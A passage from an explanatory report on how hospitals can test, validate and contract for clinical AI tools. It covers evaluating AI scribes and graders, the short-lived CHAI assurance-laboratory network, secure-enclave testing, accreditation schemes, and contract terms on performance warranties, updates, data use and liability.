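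The guide should settle borderline cases in advance, such as whether a reasonable inference counts as an error when a doctor says "your chest sounds fine" and the note says "lungs clear, no wheeze". In one vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, treating reasonable clinical inferences as supported changed the share of flagged notes almost fourfold.

Reviewers should not know which product wrote a note, or whether a clinician wrote it. Including clinicians' own notes gives the hospital a baseline.

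At least two clinicians should score some of the same notes independently. Percentage agreement can be misleading when errors are uncommon. Suppose each reviewer flags 10 of 100 notes, and they both flag the same five. They agree on 90 notes, the five they both flagged and the 85 they both passed, but chance alone would produce agreement on 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

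Agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44 here, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The hospital should have the reviewers discuss their disagreements, rewrite the guide and score a fresh batch. General quality scales have the same problem. In a study cited by Fox and colleagues, raters scored 220 emergency department notes twice on the widely used PDQI-9 scale, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.07.

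AI graders can check thousands of notes, but a hospital first has to compare their scores with people's. Wisconsin's team built a language model to check whether diagnosis codes matched the notes, and its scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of professional coders, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025). The team used it to find that coding accuracy had fallen from 79% to 35% after a note template changed, and then fixed the problem. A high correlation doesn't guarantee correct scores, because a grader that always gave two points too many would still correlate perfectly with the coders. The hospital should also compare the average scores and examine the notes on which the grader and the clinicians disagree.

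AI graders are probably better at checking the statements in a note than at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a benchmark in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in generated summaries, but that test could not detect omissions. Giving the grader the clinician's list of required facts should help. The hospital can also test the grader by planting errors, such as deleting the allergy from 50 notes. If the grader finds only 30 of the deletions, it misses 40% of that kind of error, and the hospital should not rely on it to confirm that notes are safe.

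The next step is to see what clinicians do with the drafts. For its study *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, an emergency department at St Vincent's Hospital in Melbourne collected the transcript, the uncorrected AI note and the final note for each visit. With all three, a hospital can count the errors in the draft and those that remain after correction. If 40 drafts contain a serious error and 15 still do after doctors sign them, the doctors corrected 25. A silent trial can't provide this figure, because no one corrects the notes. The hospital should log correction time in the same pilot, so that it doesn't mistake signing without reading for an efficiency gain.

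The original recordings remain useful after the purchase. None of the three products that Fox and colleagues tested gave a version number, so a buyer may not be able to tell when the software has changed. The buyer can check for changes by rerunning the same recordings every few months, or after each update if the contract requires the vendor to announce them, and comparing the new notes with the old ones.

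### What a strong developer result leaves open

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in *Science* of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system diagnosed 83% correctly, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

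The differences are large, and the physicians had the kind of reference help they would use at work. A hospital can reasonably conclude that the system is much better than generalists at diagnosing difficult cases from the information in such a simulation. That is better evidence than an unexplained accuracy figure in a brochure, and a good reason to test the system.

Real patients are less orderly than simulated cases. They forget when symptoms began, give different answers to different people and leave before their test results arrive. A hospital may also have specialists available, so a comparison with generalists working alone could overstate what it would gain. Even among the emergency cases, the physicians got fewer than half right, which suggests that those cases were harder than the ones doctors see on a normal shift or that the simulation left out things doctors rely on, such as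 how the patient looks.

The system's effect on easy cases could matter as much as its success on hard ones. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients are as difficult as the journal's cases. If doctors followed the system on all 100 and it performed as it did in the study, they would make 47 more correct diagnoses. But if its suggestions also led them to a wrong diagnosis in 5% of the other 900 cases, they would make 45 new mistakes. The hospital would also pay for any extra tests the system recommended.

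Before buying, the hospital would need to confirm that the product on sale is the version Microsoft tested, and run it on a random sample of its own patients, including many with nothing seriously wrong. Doctors should record their diagnosis before and after seeing the system's advice, so that the hospital can count how often the advice corrects a mistake and how often it causes one.

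## Assurance laboratories, accreditation and other outside checks

Few hospitals can do all of this testing themselves. In 2024 Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he knew of no American health system that could do the validation AI needs, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*. Sanford Health, which runs 48 medical centres in the Midwest, has a data team that tests each new product. David Newman, its chief medical officer for virtual care, called the work incredibly resource-intensive. He had counted 22 emails from AI companies in one day.

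An outside body could test a tool once and give every buyer the result. It could also inspect the company that makes the tool or the hospital that uses it. These inspections are easier but reveal much less about whether the tool works.

### The plan for a national network

Shah, Halamka, Saria and colleagues (2024) proposed the best-known scheme for shared testing in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, published online in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. They wrote that the United States had no public, nationwide way to evaluate health AI objectively, and called for a public-private network of assurance laboratories. These independent bodies would test vendors' tools on data the vendors do not control.

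*Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2024) lists five tasks for the network's laboratories: measuring a tool's accuracy and bias, checking its performance in patient subgroups, studying how staff use it, simulating its effects when few staff are free to act on its output, and monitoring it after installation. A well-staffed hospital might run most of these tests itself. The laboratories' results could go into a public national registry, according to *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* in Applied Clinical Trials. Shah and colleagues wanted the same rigour for tools that no regulator reviews, such as those for billing and scheduling.

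Sharing audits could save hospitals a great deal of work, and those without data scientists would gain the most. Shah co-wrote an audit of Epic's end-of-life model at Stanford that took about 115 hours of staff time per department. If 200 hospitals each ran one such audit on the same product, they would spend 23,000 hours. A laboratory could spend 2,300 hours on it, twenty times as long as any one hospital, and still use only a tenth of that total.

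Shah and colleagues also considered local, government and commercial laboratories. Halamka and Cerrato explain that smaller hospitals could not match the resources of large academic centres if every provider had to build its own laboratory, and that laboratories run by large AI developers would raise ethical problems. The *JAMA* paper suggested starting with a few laboratories that would try different approaches.

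CHAI, whose board included Shah, Halamka and Saria, was more ambitious. In March 2024 its chief executive, Brian Anderson, expected about 30 laboratories within the year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. Each would hold past patient records from its part of the country, so that a buyer could look for results from patients like its own. CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* says the coalition would certify laboratories under ISO 17025, an international standard for the competence and impartiality of testing laboratories, and make the results public.

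Anderson compared the network to *Consumer Reports* and to Underwriters Laboratories, whose sticker shows that an appliance meets a safety standard. The comparison is limited because a sepsis model's performance depends on the hospital, while an appliance that is safe in one kitchen will almost certainly be safe in another.

### Who would pay, and who would see the data

By August 2024, about 32 of CHAI's member organisations were interested in becoming assurance laboratories, and CHAI promised to announce the first two by the end of the year. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* reports that about 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas in October and were still debating who the laboratories' customers would be.

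Vendors preparing for FDA review had an obvious reason to pay for a test. The members found it harder to decide who should pay when a hospital wanted a product tested before buying it. A doctor from a large academic centre thought the hospital should, because hospitals already pay for their own trials. Others thought vendors should contribute, since they make the money, but some feared that vendors who paid would expect approval in return. A vendor could also recover the cost by raising its price.

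A public registry makes it even harder to charge buyers. Once one hospital has paid for a test, the others can read the result for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. A fee for using the registry would solve that problem but shut out the hospitals with the least money. The members did not yet know whether CHAI would charge a fee.

They also disagreed about how specialised a laboratory should be. One person compared the differences among AI products to those between a microwave, a boat and an airplane. But a laboratory that learned enough to test one kind of imaging tool well might not find enough customers to survive.

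They also had not settled who would see which information. Health systems and companies both worried about exposing their intellectual property to a laboratory inside a competing institution. Some members suggested that ten rich health systems could do the first tests and publish the results for everyone, but tests on those systems' patients might miss problems that would appear in a rural hospital.

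Federal officials promoted the idea anyway. In September 2024, Andrea Palm, deputy secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), announced that the Biden administration would launch a national network. Anderson said at the time he did not know what the announcement meant, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

### From testing to monitoring

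CHAI dropped the network in early 2025. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the coalition changed its mind after a series of conversations, including one with a hospital he described as among the best resourced in the country. The hospital was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of AI models and could not afford to add many more. Anderson said that doctors and nurses cared most about "the post-deployment monitoring", not the tests before purchase, as CHAI had assumed.

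The coalition did not tell the public about this until June 2025. By then it had certified BeeKeeperAI, a company that would test heart failure models on data from two medical schools, and it soon added four companies that help hospitals manage the AI they already use. Anderson attributed the change to "naming conventions" and told members that the laboratories were "not dead". But a company that a hospital pays to monitor its installed tools does a different job from a laboratory that tests products for prospective buyers. Anderson has since called the laboratory idea a misstep. In February 2026 CHAI was replacing the scheme with a broader partner programme, and one of the companies, Signal1, said CHAI had asked participants to stop calling themselves certified.

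Anderson may be right about what his members wanted, but his evidence is thin. A rich hospital with many tools already installed will naturally worry about monitoring them. The laboratories were supposed to help hospitals that can't test products before buying them, and those hospitals may have had different priorities.

Vendors had little reason to volunteer their products for testing either. BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, Michael Blum, said in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* that many developers claim to have a model ready for testing when they don't. Others, he said, are already starting to sell theirs, and another validation "could create waves for them". A company with paying customers gains little from a second good result and could lose sales over a bad one. Low demand for testing before purchase may therefore reflect vendors' interests as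 well as hospitals'.

Smaller efforts have continued. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a laboratory for predictive models of heart disease and related conditions. The National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, has recommended an AI assurance laboratory, but as a resource for researchers, not for hospitals choosing a product (NIH, 2026).

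### Competitors as examiners

Start-ups and their investors objected to the network almost as soon as CHAI announced it. Halamka, who chaired CHAI's board and ran the Mayo Clinic's data and AI business, expected major universities to host most of the laboratories. Julie Yoo of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Politico that several of the likely examiners ran their own AI incubators, whose products could compete with the ones they tested (Reader, 2024). Yoo's firm invests in start-ups, so it had its own interest in the outcome. But the conflict she described was real, because a university could help its own product by delaying a rival's test or making it unusually hard, without falsifying anything.

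Critics also feared regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the body that is supposed to regulate them. At a hearing in May 2024, the Republican congresswoman Mariannette Miller-Meeks said that CHAI and similar organisations showed clear signs of attempting it, according to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*. Two federal officials, Micky Tripathi and Troy Tazbaz, held non-voting seats on CHAI's board until July 2024. Tazbaz, who directed the FDA's digital health centre, acknowledged in an interview that the agency had no authority to regulate the laboratories (Medtech Insight, *AI Assurance Lab Concept Leaves Potential Regulatory Gap*). A vendor therefore could not have appealed to the FDA if a laboratory had favoured its owner's products.

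In October 2025, the Trump administration took up the same complaints. Jim O'Neill, the deputy secretary of HHS, and Marty Makary, the head of the FDA, wrote in *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* in the Washington Examiner that the Biden administration had given CHAI and its "Big Tech backers" the power to regulate and stifle start-ups. They called the arrangement a "virtual and unethical syndicate" and said they would not force taxpayers to fund assurance laboratories. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, warned of a "regulatory cartel" on October 8, according to *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* in Becker's Hospital Review.

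CHAI had no power to regulate, as O'Neill himself stressed to Politico. Vendors could ignore it, and hospitals could still buy from them. O'Neill and Makary had a better case about what might have followed, because days before Trump took office, HHS had published a plan that raised the possibility of new rules to support public-private testing of AI. If the government had made a laboratory's approval compulsory, the institutions running the laboratories would have gained power over their competitors.

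Anderson replied in a letter to members that CHAI "has no regulatory mission or role". He told Gizmodo that about 700 of CHAI's 3,000 members were start-ups, which joined to learn what hospitals wanted to buy, and that no company had more than one seat in a working group. Membership numbers don't fully answer the objection, because the founding partners, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, also had guaranteed seats on a board that advised CHAI's directors. O'Neill later said that companies could speak to the government directly without paying dues to anyone (Fierce Healthcare's *Deputy Secretary O’Neill talks radical transformation of government and AI*).

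CHAI had abandoned the laboratories months before the attack, but Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition after it. O'Neill had told Politico that the administration supported transparency so that buyers could make better-informed decisions. Less than three months later, his department proposed ending the rule that required software developers to disclose how their predictive tools performed.

### Can one laboratory speak for every hospital?

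Other critics doubted that a central test could predict how a tool would perform elsewhere. Shamim Nemati of the University of California San Diego told Reader that AI needs to be tested in many settings beyond large academic centres and fine-tuned at every site that uses it. Nemati would have preferred government-regulated clinical trials at several sites. Anderson answered, correctly, that tests on past records would cost less, but such tests can't show whether a tool changes care.

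Researchers in other specialties have reached similar conclusions. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of AI for heart ultrasound, notes growing calls to test models at each clinical site before use and check them regularly afterward. Califf, who supported the laboratories, also said that hospitals have to validate AI in the situation where they will use it. CHAI agreed, at least formally, describing its laboratories as a complement to local validation.

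The history of Epic's first sepsis model suggests that an outside test can still be very useful. Michigan's independent result predicted the model's performance at nine other hospitals much better than Epic's own figure did. If a laboratory had run that test before hundreds of hospitals switched the model on, many of them might have waited.

But an outside test is a poor guide to how a hospital should configure a model locally. Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second model at four health systems, which needed very different alert thresholds. So a laboratory in one of them could have told a hospital that the model ranked patients fairly well, but not where to set its threshold. Thirty laboratories would have shown how much results varied, which may have been the best argument for CHAI's large network over a single national centre.

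### How a test in a secure enclave works

BeeKeeperAI's heart failure project, announced in May 2025, came closest to the original idea. It tackles the problem that worried the members in Las Vegas, which is that vendors don't want to hand over their models, nor hospitals their patients' records.

The company's software, EscrowAI, uses a secure enclave, or trusted execution environment. This is a sealed-off area of a computer's processor and memory. Code and data stay encrypted outside it, and even the people who run the computer can't read what is inside. The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta supply the patient data. Based on the descriptions in CHAI's *BeeKeeperAI* and BeeKeeperAI's own announcement, a test goes roughly like this:

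1. The vendor and the medical school approve a project statement. It describes the model, the data the model needs, the results the test will produce and any conflicts of interest.
2. The school prepares records that match the vendor's specification and attests that they do. The heart failure data include clinical and demographic details and social factors that affect health.
3. The vendor sends its model, protected by encryption, into the school's own computing environment. The records stay where they are.
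4. The model scores the patients inside the enclave. The vendor can't see the records, and the school can't see how the model works.
5. The agreed results come out as a performance report, along with a permanent record of which versions of the model and data the test used.

For a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, the report might give AUROC, calibration, and the sensitivity and PPV at the vendor's threshold, separately for each school. BeeKeeperAI never takes possession of the model or the records. Accounts differ on whether the schools first remove names and other identifiers. Fierce Healthcare describes the data as de-identified, while CHAI says the method protects privacy without relying on de-identification.

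An enclave protects confidential information, but it can't ensure that a test is fair. Because the vendor specifies the data, it could request only patients with a recent heart scan and complete laboratory results, leaving out the patients with patchy records for whom its model does worst. It could also run ten versions of the model on the same patients and advertise only the best result. The permanent record would include all ten runs, but a buyer would need permission to see it. Testing on prepared data also won't reveal faults in a live feed.

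CHAI's biggest retreat from its original plan concerns publication. Anderson had promised report cards for everyone to see, but under the BeeKeeperAI arrangement the vendor decides whether and when to publish results on CHAI's registry. A registry of results that vendors chose to release will make the market look better than it is. Suppose 10 of 20 tested models do well, and the vendors publish nine of the good results and one of the bad. A buyer who reads the registry would conclude that 90% of models do well, when the true figure is 50%.

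The funding also creates possible conflicts of interest. Vendors pay for the tests, at a price that depends on the data, the time and the complexity of the model. Mount Sinai, which supplies data, is an investor in BeeKeeperAI. Both organisations disclose the investment, and CHAI's rules forbid anyone to withhold unfavourable data or tie payment to a good result. If BeeKeeperAI fails to enforce the rules on conflicts of interest, CHAI can give it a written warning, then suspend its certification for three months, then remove the certification for at least a year.

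When the project began, Blum had no models in testing or in the pipeline. Blum thought a simple test could take a week or two and would not be particularly expensive, and hoped to cover dozens of other uses within three to six months.

The technology in the heart failure project could be used to test models on a buyer's own patients, though the project does not do this. A hospital that had prepared its records could run a vendor's model in an enclave before signing a contract and see how well it performed, without giving either side a reason to fear theft. The hospital would still need people to choose the cases, define the outcomes and assemble the data, work that small hospitals struggle to staff.

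### What accreditors and standards bodies check

As the assurance laboratories declined, other organisations began to offer accreditation, certification and voluntary standards. These schemes have similar names, but they differ in who is inspected and whether anyone outside the company does the inspecting.

| Check | What it covers | Who verifies it | Does the reviewer measure a tool's accuracy? |
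|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave test | One version of one tool on prepared data | The medical school attests to the data; the software records the run | Yes |
| URAC accreditation | How a developer or user manages AI, including risk, data, contracts and monitoring | URAC | No |
| Joint Commission certification | How a hospital or health system governs and monitors its AI | The Joint Commission | No |
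| Consumer Technology Association standard | A developer's data checks, quality control and testing for predictive tools | The developer itself | No outside reviewer |

URAC, which has accredited health care organisations for 35 years, launched its AI programme in September 2025, with one track for developers and another for users. Its chief executive, Shawn Griffin, told Fierce Healthcare that reviewers look at "the quality of the program, not the commas or the coding in the tool".

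URAC gave its first three health care AI accreditations to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx in August 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). The review prompted RediMinds, which uses AI in resolving disputes, to write formal policies on unapproved AI tools and to restrict what staff could enter into public chatbots. These changes are useful to a buyer worried about privacy, but they don't show how often the company's own tools are right.

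The Joint Commission's programme, launched in June 2026, grew out of its partnership with CHAI, which published playbooks to help hospitals prepare. The certification is voluntary and covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and staff training and transparency, as the law firm HLB (2026) explains. The Joint Commission certifies organisations that use AI, most of which are buyers, and doesn't evaluate individual products. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey health system, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate. A vendor that sells to Hackensack can't reasonably present that certificate as evidence for its own product.

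The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, published its standard for predictive health AI in September 2025. It covers data verification, explainability, quality control, recalibration and testing at deployment, so it comes closer than the other two programmes to covering what determines accuracy. However, developers declare their own compliance. The association doesn't review them or issue a badge, and it doesn't know how many use the standard. The standard also excludes generative AI and scribes. A buyer could still use it by asking a vendor that claims to comply for the results of each required test.

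The American College of Radiology announced on December 2, 2026 that it will accredit radiology facilities for how they govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). Governments may eventually require such accreditation. Griffin says that more than 20 states have approached URAC, but that regulators hesitate to require accreditation when few organisations have it, and organisations hesitate to seek it until a regulator does.

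A good process doesn't guarantee a good tool. The University of Michigan had a machine learning committee but still had a poor sepsis model, and the committee was useful only because its chair helped test the model. An accreditor would have learned a great deal about the model by asking for the committee's last three local tests and what the hospital did about them, rather than only confirming that the committee existed.

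It is too early to tell whether accredited vendors sell more accurate tools. URAC made its first awards only four months ago, and three organisations are too few for a comparison. A proper study would run the same tests on products from accredited and unaccredited vendors and count how many in each group met their advertised accuracy. If half of the unaccredited vendors' products and three-quarters of the accredited vendors' products met it, the study would need about 58 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Accreditation might not have caused that difference, because careful companies may be more likely to seek it, but the certificate could still help buyers identify more accurate products.

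URAC's standards cover continuous monitoring, so an accredited vendor should have performance records for the tools it has already sold. A buyer can ask to see them.

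## Contract terms that hold a vendor to its claims

What a vendor owes usually depends on the contract, whatever its sales staff promised, so a hospital can choose and test a tool carefully and still have no remedy if it later falls short. Studies of signed AI contracts are scarce, partly because buyers and vendors tend to keep them confidential. A few buyers have described individual terms, such as Cleveland Clinic's onboarding milestones and McLeod's usage-based price, but neither concerns accuracy. Most public information comes from lawyers' advice and templates. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's 2026 guide, for example, has 17 sample clauses for commercial contracts, with blanks for the parties to fill in.

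### From sales claim to legal promise

Under American sales law, a vendor's factual statement about its product can become an express warranty, a binding promise, if it forms part of the basis of the deal. An example is a claim in the vendor's slides that its sepsis alert finds 80% of cases. Vague praise such as "industry-leading accuracy" generally doesn't create a warranty. Courts disagree about whether sales law covers software that customers rent by subscription.

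The written contract often removes the promise anyway. In a disclaimer, the vendor may provide the tool "as is" and decline to warrant its output. Under an entire-agreement clause, the contract replaces everything the parties said or wrote beforehand, which can include the slides and the vendor's answers to the hospital's questionnaire. The hospital could still sue for fraud, but it would generally have to show that the vendor knew the claim was false or didn't care whether it was true, and that the hospital reasonably relied on it. Reliance is harder to show if the hospital has signed a statement that it relied on nothing outside the contract. A state can act against misleading advertising, as Texas did with Pieces, but a hospital can't count on that to get its money back.

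Epstein Becker Green's *Essential Checklist* (2025), which draws on the law firm's work for health care institutions, reports that most AI vendors disclaim warranties about the accuracy of output because generative AI is unpredictable, though it gives no count. *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* (2026) found similar language in the public terms for general-purpose assistants. OpenAI's terms, for example, make users responsible for checking output and for all the risk of using it. Those aren't hospital contracts, but a scribe company that builds on another firm's model under similar terms may have no way to recover its own losses, which gives it a reason to refuse a warranty.

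A hospital can protect itself by attaching the vendor's validation report and questionnaire answers to the contract and having the vendor warrant them. A warranty that the tool will reach a stated performance figure at the hospital gives more protection than a warranty that the report is accurate, which covers only a past test somewhere else. A warranty of the report's accuracy would probably not have helped Michigan with Epic's first sepsis model, because Epic's figure may well have been correct under its own definition of sepsis.

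In the Council's sample language, the vendor guarantees 99.9% uptime and a minimum model accuracy, with the accuracy figure and the method of measuring it left for the parties to fill in. But the sample attaches an automatic remedy only to uptime, with a suggested credit of 5% for each shortfall of 0.1%. In a 30-day month, the system can be down for 43 minutes without penalty, and another 43 minutes triggers the credit. If the model missed half of all cases while the server ran perfectly, the hospital would get no credit. It could give notice of a breach and eventually terminate, or it could sue for damages, but then it would have to prove what the failure cost. Epstein Becker Green recommends specific performance metrics instead of broad accuracy guarantees, along with remedies designed for failures in health care. This is better than setting a minimum accuracy, which is nearly useless as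 a measure for rare conditions.

### Drafting a performance clause

A first draft of a performance clause might read, "The Vendor guarantees a PPV of at least 20%," where PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of alerts that are correct. The hospital then checks 100 alerts and finds that 15 were correct. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 23%, so the tool may be worse than promised or the hospital may have been unlucky. The hospital will argue that 15 is less than 20, the vendor will argue that the sample is too small, and the clause doesn't settle the dispute.

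The parties could agree to count literally, so that anything under 20 in 100 is a breach. But a tool with a true PPV of exactly 20% would then fail almost half the time. They could lower the pass mark to protect the vendor from bad luck, but with only 100 alerts most poor tools would pass too. A larger sample solves both problems:

| The vendor is in breach if | Chance that a tool with a true PPV of 20% fails | Chance that a tool with a true PPV of 15% fails |
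|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 of 100 alerts are true | 46% | 89% |
| Fewer than 14 of 100 alerts are true | 5% | 35% |
| Fewer than 85 of 500 alerts are true | 4% | 88% |

A better draft, with invented details, would be:

> At a threshold of 25, version 3.2 will have a PPV of at least 20% on the Hospital's adult medical wards. The Hospital will test this on the first alert from each of 500 consecutive stays that produce an alert, with all alerts hidden from staff. An alert is true if the patient first meets the Sepsis-3 criteria within the next 24 hours. If fewer than 85 alerts are true, the Vendor will refund half the fees for the test period and may correct the tool and repeat the test once within 90 days. If the tool fails again, or the Vendor does not repeat the test, the Hospital may end the contract at once and recover all its fees.

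At 12 alerts a day, the test would take six weeks. Counting only one alert per stay prevents a single patient with repeated alerts from deciding the result. Hiding the alerts from staff keeps their response from changing the count.

The clause still favours the vendor, because a model can reach a high PPV by flagging only the most obvious cases. The contract therefore needs a minimum sensitivity as well. If the tool performs as promised, the 500 alerts will include about 100 true cases. At a sensitivity of 60%, those 100 would come from a total of about 167 cases, enough to measure sensitivity to within 7 percentage points. A minimum of 50% would therefore catch a serious failure with little risk of failing a tool that really finds 60% of cases.

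The vendor has fair objections too. If the hospital extended the alert to healthier wards, the tool could fail the test without having changed, because PPV falls where sepsis is rarer. The draft limits the promise to named wards, and the parties could also agree to judge the tool by sensitivity and specificity when the sepsis rate falls outside a set range. The tool might also fail because the hospital's laboratory renamed a test and the model received blank values. The vendor shouldn't pay for that, but it should pay if its own software dropped the result, so both sides need logs of what the hospital sent and what the model received.

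Some vendors can't honestly promise a figure before they see local data. In Wong and colleagues' study, for example, Epic's second sepsis model had twice the PPV at one health system as at another. The parties could run a silent trial first, let the hospital withdraw if the result is poor, and then write the measured figures into the warranty. A warranty based on those figures would no longer test the sales claim, but it would protect the hospital if the tool later got worse. The Council's sample clause on drift requires the vendor to notify the hospital when performance falls by more than an agreed percentage from its baseline. The wording needs to specify whether that percentage is relative or in percentage points, because a 10% fall from a PPV of 20% could mean a fall to 18% or to 10%.

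### The right to test, publish and see the logs

A performance warranty is of little use if the hospital can't measure performance or discuss the result. The Council's sample confidentiality clause covers the other party's "performance benchmarks" and allows disclosure only to employees and contractors who need to know. The restriction lasts for a suggested five years after the contract ends. Another sample clause gives the hospital ownership of outputs and "derived insights" from its use of the tool. If a hospital measured a PPV of 12% and wanted to publish it, the vendor could object that the figure is a confidential benchmark, and the hospital could respond that it owns the figure as a derived insight.

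The contract should state that the hospital owns the results of its own tests and may publish them. Other buyers benefit most from this right, as they did when Michigan published its test of Epic's first model. A vendor might reasonably worry about a badly designed study, so the hospital could give it 30 days to comment before publication, but no veto. The sample language does protect safety reports to regulators well, because nothing in it may limit either party's obligation to make them.

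The sample clause on permitted use requires the vendor's written approval before the hospital can move from a successful pilot to full use, but it doesn't give the hospital the right to decide whether the pilot succeeded. A buyer that copied the clause would need to add its own acceptance test.

Audit rights also tend to leave out the records a hospital needs to check a model's performance. The sample audit clause lets a hospital inspect the vendor's facilities, security controls and data handling on 30 days' notice, and the incident clause requires the vendor to supply system logs after something goes wrong. Neither gives the hospital a routine copy of every score, with the time, the model version, the inputs and whether staff saw an alert. Stanford's auditors, for example, couldn't extract past scores from Epic's end-of-life model. Epstein Becker Green recommends a right of access to performance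 data. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides by the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello, lists information and support for monitoring first among the terms buyers should bargain for.

### Updates and patient data

A warranty for version 3.2 doesn't protect the hospital if the vendor installs version 3.3 without notice. The Council's sample language requires the vendor to give 30 days' notice of an update, with detailed release notes, and to install it in a test environment first. The hospital can delay or reject an update that doesn't meet its validation criteria, and the vendor must help restore the old version if performance falls. The guide suggests shorter notice for security patches, such as 72 hours.

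Thirty days is enough to check the data feed and count alerts, but often too short to measure accuracy. In 30 days, a hospital with 12 alerts a day would collect 360, fewer than the 500 in the draft clause, and the two small rural hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study would together see about 19 sepsis cases. For a major change, a hospital could ask for 60 or 90 days, or for the vendor to run both versions side by side. A vendor with hundreds of customers may refuse to maintain an old version for each one, or may charge for it, and old versions can have security flaws. A practical compromise is to accept security patches quickly and reserve the right to reject changes to the model.

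Contracts usually also need to limit what the vendor does with patient data. The Council's sample language bars the vendor from using a hospital's data to train, validate or improve any model without written consent that specifies the data, the purpose, the method of removing identifiers and the time period. Its terms for patient data also require the vendor to dispose securely of models that may contain embedded patient information when the contract ends. According to Epstein Becker Green, many health AI start-ups are surprised by how much privacy law restricts their use of data.

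Taken literally, these limits conflict with other sample clauses. The vendor must monitor its model for drift and revalidate it at least once a year, but it may not use the hospital's data to "validate" anything without consent. It could revalidate the model on other patients' data, but that would reveal little about how the model performs at this hospital. The hospital should therefore consent in writing to monitoring and any local retraining it wants, while still refusing to let the vendor use its records to build products for other customers.

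### Who pays if a patient sues

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, such as legal costs and damages. Without one, if a patient sues, the hospital might pay the whole claim and then have to sue the vendor to recover the money. In the Council's sample language, the vendor indemnifies the hospital against claims arising from the tool's output, "subject to Customer's proper use". The hospital indemnifies the vendor if the hospital misuses the tool by not following the documentation and training.

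Who pays for a mistake could depend on how the contract defines "proper use." Suppose a sepsis model gives a patient a low score, a busy doctor doesn't look further, and the patient dies. If the manual requires clinicians to assess every patient independently, the vendor can argue that the hospital misused the tool. The hospital might then lose its indemnity and have to indemnify the vendor instead. A fairer clause would define misuse narrowly, for example as using the model on children when the vendor built it for adults.

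Contract language about clinicians' judgement can also affect a patient's legal case. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death lawsuit in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

A liability cap can remove most of an indemnity's value. The Council's sample caps the vendor's total liability at an agreed amount, with exceptions for breaches of confidentiality or data security, intellectual property infringement, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and privacy violations. The guide's commentary advises against inappropriately capping damages for AI-related patient harm, but the sample doesn't list such harm as an exception. If the cap were $200,000 and a patient won $1.5 million because of an ordinary software error,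 the hospital could have to pay the remaining $1.3 million, even if the indemnity covered the claim.

Removing the cap isn't realistic for most vendors. A company that earns $100,000 a year from a hospital can't survive many claims of $1.5 million, and an indemnity from a bankrupt company is worthless. Epstein Becker Green suggests matching the cap to the clinical risk instead of using standard software terms. One way is to set a separate, higher cap for patient harm and require the vendor to carry enough insurance to cover it. Mello's slides also recommend bargaining for indemnification, adequate developer insurance, and an agreement that disclaimers in the vendor's terms of use won't apply. The hospital should also check its own insurance. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* (2026) advises clinicians to look for relevant exclusions in their professional liability policies,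 and points out that a contract doesn't override their legal duties.

How hard a buyer should negotiate depends on the tool's liability risk. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) describe careful licence negotiation as an important way for health care organisations to reduce that risk, and propose assessing it for each tool. Mello's slides list four factors: how likely the tool is to err, whether anyone would catch the mistake, how much harm it could do, and how easily an injured patient could win compensation. A doctor has a chance to notice when an AI scribe leaves out a stopped medicine, but may not have one when software moves an urgent scan down a reading list.

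Mello and Guha expect that patients may struggle to bring claims, let alone win them, until the law adapts to AI. In Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn*, Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen says this is partly because patients have limited access to information about how a product works, find it difficult to suggest a reasonable alternative design, and must prove that the AI caused the injury. The hospital and vendor may also blame each other, or may already have shifted liability between them by contract. These obstacles may not protect hospitals much, because a patient who can't show what was wrong with the software may still be able to show that the hospital or doctor was careless. Mello thinks courts can resolve these questions but expects inconsistencies at first, and the uncertainty raises costs.

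### Payment tied to results, and the way out

Some buyers may prefer to pay only for results. This works best when the vendor controls the result and the hospital can measure it. For example, a hospital could hold back a fifth of the annual fee until the tool passes its yearly retest. McLeod's usage-based price protects McLeod if clinicians stop using the scribe, but not if they keep using it and it makes mistakes.

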